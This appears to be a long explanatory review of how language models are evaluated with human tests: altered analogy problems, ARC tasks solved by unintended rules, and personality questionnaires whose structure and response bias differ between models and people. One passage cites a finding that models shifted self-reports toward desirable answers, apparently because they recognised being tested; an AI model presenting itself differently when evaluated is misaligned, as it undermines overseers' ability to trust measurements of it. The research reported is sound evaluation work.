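Recent models can find a plainly stated fact in a short text without background knowledge, since even the older models in the Zogloxian experiment could do it. The strongest models also get most of their marks without relying on clues in the answer options. The models that Balepur and colleagues tested did far better on ARC with the question than with the answer options alone. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports that large models answer examination reading questions very accurately when given the passages, though the questions that are hard for them may not be the ones that are hard for people. The steep losses that Jia and Liang measured were in systems trained specifically for SQuAD, so they aren't evidence of a weakness in current models.

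A model that can answer without a shortcut may still use one when it is available. If its answer agrees with both the passage and common knowledge, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls for better indicators of whether a model has successfully used the text it was given.

High scores on short passages also don't establish that a model can read a long document. The College Board compared the SAT's short passages with longer ones, using data from nearly 200,000 students, and found that length made no meaningful difference to performance. This helps justify testing students with short passages, but it isn't evidence that a model can combine a definition on page 3 of a contract with an exception on page 80.

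The lawyer with the termination clause can check some of this directly. If most contracts of that kind require 30 days' notice, a model that answers "30 days" may have taken that from the clause or from what is usual in such contracts. She can change the period to 47 days in a copy, tell the model to answer only from the document, and ask again. If it still answers "30 days", it has not used the clause correctly. If it answers "47 days", it has found the number, and she can then ask whether a client who gave notice 40 days before leaving gave enough.

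## Analogy problems and their altered versions

Researchers have altered analogy problems to remove answers that a model could give from habit, much as one might change 30 days to 47 in a copy of a contract. Psychologists count analogy problems among the best measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Tests for people use analogy problems partly because a candidate has to work out an unfamiliar rule on the spot. The score is also informative beyond the test, because people who do well on verbal analogies tend to do well on visual and mathematical ones. Neither reason necessarily holds for a language model. Its training data may include thousands of similar puzzles, and it may be good at analogies in text but bad at analogies in pictures.

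### One problem in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string problems in the 1980s as a simple way to study analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. They notice that the last letter has moved forward one place in the alphabet, and they do the same to l.

An altered version tells the solver to use a different alphabet. Suppose that e and m change places:

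| | Ordinary alphabet | Altered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of letters | … c d **e** f … k l **m** n … | … c d **m** f … k l **e** n … |
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | a b c d → a b c m |
| Question | i j k l → ? | i j k l → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | i j k e |

The rule is the same in both columns, but in the altered alphabet the letter after l is e. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m. A solver who thinks the rule is "replace the last letter with m" will give the same answer, because that rule fits the example but misses the relation. Letter-string problems have no single correct answer, so experimenters have to decide which answer shows that the solver found the abstract relation.

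The problems get harder when the second string differs from the first in another way. For instance, when its letters are doubled, i i j j k k l l has to become i i j j k k m m.

### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared people with a late-2022 version of GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy. They invented one kind, the digit matrix, so that it would be new to both the people and the model. In an easy example, the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank. Each row contains the same three digits, so the missing one is 5.

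In the story problems, the test-taker has to match stories by their causes and effects. In one problem, a mule called Julius suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In one comparison story, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but she can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they were probably boring. The first story is the better match because the girl, like Julius, wants to check a suspicion.

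| Task | Students tested | Odds ratio, GPT-3 to students |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, writing the answer | 40 | 1.88 |
| Digit matrices, choosing from a list | 40 | 6.27 |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 |
| Stories | 54 | 0.37 |

The odds ratio compares GPT-3's odds of a right answer with the students' odds. If students solved half of the letter-string problems, a ratio of 1.76 would mean that GPT-3 solved about 64 per cent. The fourth task used word analogies of the "hand is to glove" type. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on three collections and slightly worse on another. Students' scores varied a lot. The best student solved every matrix, and 15 of the 54 chose the right story every time.

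Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them. Since the digit matrices were new, the model could not have memorised their answers. But a digit matrix is a regular pattern of text with its last piece missing, and GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its scores on letter-string problems also fell when the experimenters left out the opening words "Let's try to complete the pattern", but stayed within the human range.

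### What happened when the problems changed

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that these methods could not establish a general ability to reason about new problems. They gave GPT-3 letter strings with shuffled alphabets and with larger gaps between letters, and it did much worse than people on all but one type of problem.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested alterations more systematically. For the letter strings, they recruited 263 people online and either moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. For the matrices, they recruited 301 people and either moved the blank away from the bottom right corner or replaced the digits with symbols. The letter-string figures below are averages over ordinary and altered alphabets.

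| Problems | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest | 75.4% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings, one added complication | 35.8% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

On the simplest letter strings, people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did worse, especially with symbols. GPT-3 averaged 48.8 per cent. People did worse on the harder problems, and their accuracy fell substantially when a problem combined symbols with one added complication. The claim that people do about as well on altered problems is therefore well supported only for easy letter strings and matrices.

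Replacing the digits in the matrices with symbols made almost no difference, so familiarity with digits can't explain the models' original scores. Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. One plausible reason is that the puzzle is a text to continue only when the blank is in the last cell. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could find the blank. GPT-4 located it in all nine positions and GPT-3.5 in six, so misreading the layout might explain some of GPT-3.5's failures but probably not GPT-4's.

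For the stories, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 245 people and varied which answer came first. People chose correctly 78 per cent of the time in either order. GPT-4 was right in all 18 problems when the correct story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second. Its overall score of 86 per cent was higher than people's, but it depended partly on a tendency to choose the first option. When they reworded the correct story so that its sentences no longer paralleled the original's, GPT-4 fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people from 78 to 70. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

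If a person solves a simple letter-string problem in the ordinary alphabet, an examiner can expect her to solve it in an altered one, but these results show that the same expectation was wrong for the GPT models. GPT-4 still solved nearly half of the simplest problems, and blind guessing would almost never succeed because the solver has to write out the answer. The results therefore do not show that the models had no ability to find relations.

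### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper in which Lewis and Mitchell had reported similar failures. They blamed a separate weakness, which was that language models of the time were bad at counting. Their test used this alphabet:

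| Positions | Letters, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | x y l k w |
| 6 to 10 | b f z t n |
| 11 to 15 | j r q a h |
| 16 to 20 | v g m u o |
| 21 to 26 | p d i c s e |

Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and the question is what p d i c should change to. In the reordered alphabet, b, f, z and t are in positions 6 to 9 and n is in position 10, so the last letter is replaced by the one after it. The letters p, d, i and c are in positions 21 to 24 and s is in position 25, so the answer is p d i s. Webb and colleagues argued that the solver has to convert letters into positions like this, and that a model that miscounts will fail even if it understands the analogy. Counting would then be an auxiliary task demand, like the awkward formats that Hu and Frank studied.

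They tested the idea by letting GPT-4 write and run computer code. The model was not told to count, but it often used the code to look up positions. On 120 problems, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of 196 people recruited online. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on 600 problems.

Hodel and West had published their problems before the training data for the tested version of GPT-4 ended, so two control experiments checked for contamination. GPT-4 with code did about equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet. An older version, whose training data ended before the problems appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one. Memory of the published answers therefore probably does not explain the success.

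The error counts that Webb and colleagues published show that the success was uneven. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of the 120 problems:

| What the solver had to do | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort the letters | 6 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 |

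Some of these errors followed a reasonable rule. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. This change puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, but it also swaps the second and fourth letters. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping the second and fourth letters gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors fitted a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

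The extension problems provide the best evidence that counting mattered. In ten of them, the added letter was two places further on instead of one. GPT-4 failed nine of these, treating the gap as one instead of using code to measure it. It solved the other problem, where it did measure the gap.

The main comparison is less clear because it changed two things at once. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning step by step, which might have helped even without any counting.

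Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation in their later paper, because you can find the letter after c by looking along the alphabet in front of you, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They had also asked the models directly which letter came next or before in the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and for letters that had moved, it named the previous one correctly 97 per cent of the time. It therefore had the information it needed for the simplest problems, at least when asked for it separately.

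Lewis and Mitchell showed that scores on the original problems overstated how well these models would do on altered ones. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could solve many of the altered problems with help, so its failures without it were weak evidence that it could not find the relation. Neither group tested GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code. That test would have shown how much of the improvement came from counting.

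### Right answers from unintended rules

Altering a problem can reveal that a test-taker relied on the wrong rule, but asking for the rule is more direct. A group that includes Mitchell did this with puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

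*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler collection organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People did far better than the machines at the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4, and that a version of GPT-4 that could read images did worse than the one that read text.

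By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed for text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 480 ConceptARC tasks. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule. In the text version, a digit stood for each colour. The researchers judged whether each stated rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. The table gives results for models that could run code.

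| Model | Correct grids, text | Intended rule, when the text grid was correct | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People saw the tasks as images and got 73 per cent of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did from text. When their grids were correct, they stated the intended rule 91.1 per cent of the time. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell rounds the comparison to about 70 per cent for the models and 90 per cent for people.

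One task shows why the rule matters even when the answer is right. The intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them, and return the second smallest. For a row of blue, red and green, which the text version writes as 1 2 3, both rules give 2, or red. If blue and red swap places, the row becomes 2 1 3, and the middle colour is now blue, but Claude's rule still gives red.

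An examiner treats a correct grid as evidence that the solver will succeed on other grids that follow the same rule. Suppose a person and a model each solve 80 of 100 tasks, but the person uses the intended rule in 72 of the 80 and the model in 56. If the examiner then changes the grids so that only the intended rules work, the person should solve about 72 and the model about 56, a difference that their equal scores on the original test would not have shown.

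The human figure is uncertain because it leaves out the 18.8 per cent of rules that accompanied correct grids but were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of those cases, the human share would be 74.0 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since most of the rules the researchers could classify were intended, but the true gap may be smaller than 18 points. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not use shortcuts based on the digits. Nobody has tested whether they would use such shortcuts if they saw digits.

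The rules the models stated may not be the ones they used to find their answers. The rules are still reasonable evidence, because they matched the models' grids in more than 90 per cent of cases, whether or not the grids were correct. But they were not very stable. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only a little over half of the grids. The results are therefore better evidence of how often models use shortcuts than of how a model solves any particular task.

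In the image version, by contrast, grid accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three models stated the rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini stated it in 23.5 per cent of tasks but got only 5.8 per cent of the grids right. Many mistakes came from misjudging the size of a grid or the position of an object.

### Where the ARC tests stand in 2026

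All of these models have since been superseded. In the 2024 competition on the original ARC, since renamed ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved about 54 per cent of the hidden tasks. A preview version of o3 then reached 88 per cent on a different hidden set. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score in the competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, and four teams passed 85 per cent.

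ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games. The player receives no rules or goal and has to discover both by acting. These games are closer than letter-string problems to the situations fluid intelligence is supposed to handle. The leading models have now mastered them in at least one set-up, and Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

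A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the software that connects it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reported a score of 99.9 per cent with an alternative called a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of the game. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next without any special set-up. A low score from a model that has lost its own reasoning is poor evidence that it can't work out rules.

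The claim that language models solve such puzzles only by recalling similar ones is no longer tenable, but a high score still doesn't show that a model has found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a newer model than the three in their main study, by replacing the digits in ARC grids with symbols such as ! and ?. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC tasks had made the model rely on the digits. The symbols may also have been harder for the model to read, but the researchers did not check this. In either case, the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1.

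In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to openly available models. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of tasks but all ten in only 23 per cent. One correct grid was therefore weak evidence that this model had found a general rule. But a single wrong cell makes a whole grid incorrect, and the study tested no people, so it's not clear how many tasks a careful person would get entirely right. The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than Qwen3.5-27B.

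The models' internal activity suggests that they form abstractions, though not quite the ones the test's designers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues measured how similar this activity was across tasks. In Qwen3.5-27B, two tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity to each other than to a task with a different operation in up to 73 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. For tasks that shared a ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure at the same point in the network was 64.5 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve tasks.

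Someone who understands a rule can do more than produce a new grid, so *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests five uses of each rule, including defining it as a computer program. Fifty of its tasks are new and hand-made, so that models can't rely on having seen the public ones. The name refers to Mancoridis and colleagues' concept of potemkin understanding, which here would mean producing the right grids but failing the other four uses.

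## Whether questionnaires have the same structure in people and models

Abilities that go together in people may not go together in models, which is one reason to test several uses of the same rule, as PotARCin does. Statisticians study this kind of question by looking at which answers vary together. Their fullest comparisons of people and models have used personality questionnaires. For some of these questionnaires, psychologists have answers from tens of thousands of people, know which items should go together, and have long experience checking whether the pattern holds in a new country or language.

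Most of the questionnaires measure the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Psychologists spent half a century reducing a 1936 inventory of about 18,000 trait words to these five dimensions, according to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026).

If a personality questionnaire has a different structure in models, it doesn't follow that an ability test does too. An algebra problem has a right answer, which a model that can do algebra has a way to find, whereas "I like to go to parties" has none and assumes the respondent has a body and a social life. A model might therefore answer the questionnaire out of a habit in how it uses the response scale and still do the algebra properly.

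### Three levels of invariance

The usual method is confirmatory factor analysis, in which latent variables are called factors. The analyst states in advance which items depend on which factor, sets all other loadings to zero, and checks how closely this measurement model reproduces the covariances among the answers. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Analysts usually want at least 0.95.

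To compare two groups, the analyst fits the same measurement model to both, then requires more of its parameters to be equal across the groups at each step. If the fit becomes clearly worse at a step, invariance fails at that level.

| Level | What has to be the same in both groups | What the analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the same dimensions appear at all |
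| Metric | Also the factor loadings | How the factor relates to other things in each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average levels on the factor |

Suppose that on an extraversion item with a scale from 1 to 5, people have an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. A person one unit above average in extraversion then answers 4. If models have the same intercept but a loading of 0.5, a model has to be two units above average to answer 4. Metric invariance fails, because a one-point difference in answers reflects twice as much extraversion in models as in people. If models instead have the same loading but an intercept of 3.5, metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. An average model then answers 3.5 and looks half a unit more extraverted than an average person, although both have the same level of extraversion.

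The claim that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person compares levels of a trait, so it requires scalar invariance. An analyst can test for this only if the measurement model first fits acceptably in each group separately.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Many questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. On an extraversion scale, "I am extraverted" is forward-keyed and "I am introverted" is reverse-keyed. Researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before adding up the score, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4.

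Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used such items to measure what they call agree bias:

agree bias = average of forward-keyed answers − average of flipped reverse-keyed answers

Someone who answers consistently scores about 0, and a program that always chose "strongly agree" would score 5 − 1 = 4. More than a million people who took a 50-item questionnaire online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, so these models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of people, which is unusual but not statistically significant.

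Their second experiment tested the factors. The models answered the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory-2 a hundred times, each time as a different persona, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily. No model's answers formed five separate groups of items, as people's answers do. The table shows the average fit for a measurement model with one factor per trait, and for one that divides each trait into its three published subscales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items on a scale go together, and researchers usually accept 0.7 or more.

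| | Alpha | CFI, one factor | CFI, three subscales |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers and people's answers fit about equally badly. Adding the subscales brings the fit for people close to an acceptable level but makes it much worse for GPT-4. The questionnaire's creators had also added a factor for the general tendency to agree, and with it the human data fit acceptably or nearly so. For the language models, the calculation with this factor never reached a solution. Because the basic pattern didn't hold, Sühr and colleagues could not go on to compare loadings or intercepts.

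Checking alpha alone would not have revealed this. Llama 2 had the highest alpha in the table, so its answers would have seemed unusually reliable.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain. They also gave both questionnaires about 400 times to each of three GPT models, without using personas. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits, including honesty and humility. The other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

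On the HEXACO-60, the expected six factors fitted the human answers only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5, the analysis produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so its answers could not be analysed this way. When the factors were derived from the data instead, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which have little in common except the direction of their wording.

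Peereboom and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which would have looked alarming on its own. But runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to have higher scores for honesty and humility, with a correlation of 0.40. Among people the correlation was −0.33, as one would expect. The variation in GPT-3.5's cruelty scores therefore probably did not reflect cruelty.

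### Trait and bias in 56 models

These studies covered a few models from 2023 and early 2024. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models and used reverse-keyed items to calculate how much of the difference between the models came from response bias. Response bias here means a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

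Their response model can be written with the symbols used earlier for latent variables:

x = m + kξ + b + e

Here x is the answer to an item and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait ξ is measured from that midpoint. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Each respondent has a bias b that is the same for every item, and e is noise. The trait pushes answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction.

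Two neuroticism items, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", are enough to show the difference. The four respondents are invented, and their answers contain no noise.

| Respondent | Trait ξ | Bias b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | +1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm person | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A | 0 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

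Model A looks as anxious as the anxious person on the first item alone, and as calm as the calm person on the second alone. Both components can be calculated from the two answers together. The trait is half the difference between the answers, which for Model A is (4 − 4)/2 = 0. The bias, b, is half their sum, minus the midpoint, which is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. The agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measured is twice b.

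The two people's answers to the items move in opposite directions, and the two models' answers move together. To turn this into a test for a whole sample, let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves

F = m + ξ + b

R = m − ξ + b

The midpoint is a constant and does not affect the covariance, so

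Cov(F, R) = Cov(ξ + b, −ξ + b) = −Var(ξ) + Cov(ξ, b) − Cov(b, ξ) + Var(b)

The two middle terms cancel, and the result is

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(ξ)

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative, and if they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. Under the further assumption that trait and bias are unrelated, F and R each have a variance of Var(ξ) + Var(b). Dividing the covariance by that gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives bias's share of the variance:

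Var(b) / [Var(ξ) + Var(b)] = (1 + ρ)/2

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. They had answers from 20,993 people and gave each of the 56 models every item in a fresh conversation. The table shows the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
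| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people. Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number, but without them the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, because leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

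The bias is smaller in more capable systems. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini from spring 2026, were less biased than the 46 open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. The typical proprietary model was as biased as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The person's figure also includes some noise from a single sitting, so Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average person, for whom the noise cancels out. In that comparison, the proprietary models were consistently more biased. Ten models are too few to analyze separately why they differ from one another. Among the open models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, size made little difference.

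Bias also affects how reliable a questionnaire appears. If every item is forward-keyed, a respondent's bias raises or lowers all the answers together, just as a trait would. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 measures, including risk-taking questionnaires and choices between lotteries, where a habit of picking option B can look like a taste for risk. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced measures, the models' answers to different items were almost unrelated. Across the 29 measures, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of the answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

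Training that rewards models for agreeing with users can't fully explain the bias, although Sühr and colleagues suggested it as a cause in 2023. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no general tendency to agree when he asked five models about legal texts in several wordings. When he turned a choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question in English, every model moved towards "no". When he asked whether the model *disagreed*, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still gave more "no" answers than the original choice implied. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

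Braun found response bias on questions with right answers, so it is not confined to personality questionnaires. The bias raised or lowered a model's accuracy depending on which mistakes the model already made. A model that wrongly accepted many clauses could improve by saying "no" more often. But an ability test in which "yes" is usually correct could underrate a model that tends to say "no".

The shares of variance describe differences between models, not what any one model is like. If all 56 models were equally and genuinely agreeable, the trait variance would be zero and bias would account for everything. The ξ in the formula stands for anything that moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers apart. That could be a personality trait, but it could also be a wish to look good, since most people know that it is better to keep calm than to worry. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric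 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers shifted towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items, apparently because the models recognised that they were being tested. Meyer and colleagues' method would count such a shift as trait.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

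If models differ mostly in how they respond and only slightly in separate traits, their scores on questionnaires about unrelated subjects should rise and fall together. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that they largely do. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality and values to anxiety and conspiracy beliefs, reduced each questionnaire to one score, and looked for the weighted sum of the 45 scores that captured the most variance. This sum, the first principal component, explained 47.1 per cent of the variance between models, and the second component explained 12.0 per cent.

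The score used for each questionnaire was the main dimension along which the models differed on it, not the score a psychologist would normally calculate. The 47.1 per cent is therefore a share of the variance in these summary scores, and does not directly show how much of the variation in single answers the component explains.

To find out what the component was, three psychology interns rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end of the component tended to agree with items about inner life and bodily sensations, while models at the other end tended to agree with items that make a person look good. Six rated properties explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. The six did not include the direction of keying, so a general tendency to answer towards one end of the scale could explain some of the rest.

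Scores on the component did not group by company. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

Such scores are hard to interpret. For example, an anxiety inventory counts a report of no dizziness as a sign of calm. A person who reports none is probably fairly calm, but a model may report none because it has no body. If another model claims to feel dizzy, the difference could come from how their developers trained the two models to talk about themselves.

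### Factors that match by chance

Some researchers have reported that models reproduce human factors quite well. A common measure is Tucker's φ (phi), which compares the loadings a₁, a₂, … on a factor in one group with the loadings b₁, b₂, … in the other:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, is 1 when the loadings are proportional, but it can also be high when they aren't. For example, three items might have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in a model. The item with the highest loading in people has the lowest in the model, yet φ is 1.46/1.49, or about 0.98, because all the loadings are large and positive.

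Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, therefore compared each φ with the values that arise by chance. They had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 37 models details such as age, education and job for 100 of those employees and asked the models to answer as them. To get the chance values, they shuffled the item labels in each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ each time.

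On a questionnaire about work engagement, the average φ was 0.859, compared with 0.764 for shuffled items, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the average φ was 0.828, but shuffled items gave only 0.365, and all 30 models for which the analysis worked were clearly above chance. The work performance result is better evidence of shared structure despite its lower average, and it shows that models playing the part of particular people can reproduce some of the structure in human answers.

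### Which population?

Factor analysis needs a population, because loadings come from differences among respondents. It is obvious who the respondents are in a study of people, but researchers studying models have used three kinds of population, and a factor means something different in each.

| Respondents | What differs between them | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Many models | Training data, size, later training | How training makes models differ |
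| One model in many personas | The description in the prompt | How the model expects human traits to go together |
| One model, many runs | Chance in choosing each word | Which answers happen to vary together within one model |

Repeated runs of one model are the hardest to compare with people. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker (2025) had six open models each answer a 32-item humour questionnaire 1,000 times. He then compared the pattern of correlations between items in each model's answers with the pattern in people's answers, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The models scored between −0.07 and 0.16, while random samples of 100 people from the same survey scored between 0.78 and 0.89 when compared with one another.

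The gap is large, but a single person might produce one too. Suppose somebody with a settled sense of humour answered the questionnaire 1,000 times, forgetting each previous attempt. Her answers would vary only through small accidents, and there is no reason for those accidents to follow the four styles of humour that distinguish her from other people. One would therefore expect low similarity from a model with a fixed disposition as well as from one with none. Peereboom and colleagues concede a similar point about their own repeated runs, since nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. They add that the relations between the scores should still have made sense, and GPT-3.5's did not.

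Personas create the variation that repeated runs lack, and results with them have improved since 2023. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models detailed information about real people and had them answer two Big Five questionnaires in those people's place. They then used an analysis that sorts items into clusters. On the first questionnaire, one model, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the five expected clusters however much information it received, and most of the others reproduced them at least partly. Metric invariance still failed. In every comparison with people, more than half the items had significantly different loadings. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half did, but the human answers didn't form five clean clusters there either.

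Success with personas is evidence that a model knows how traits go together in people, which it could have learned from text. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* cites a 2024 study that recovered factors like the Big Five without a questionnaire, using the probabilities a model assigned to adjectives. A novelist who can answer convincingly for a hundred characters shows a good grasp of personality, but the answers reveal little about the novelist's own personality. Similarly, finding five distinct factors across a hundred personas would help a researcher simulate a survey, but it would not show whether the model itself has a personality that the questionnaire can measure.

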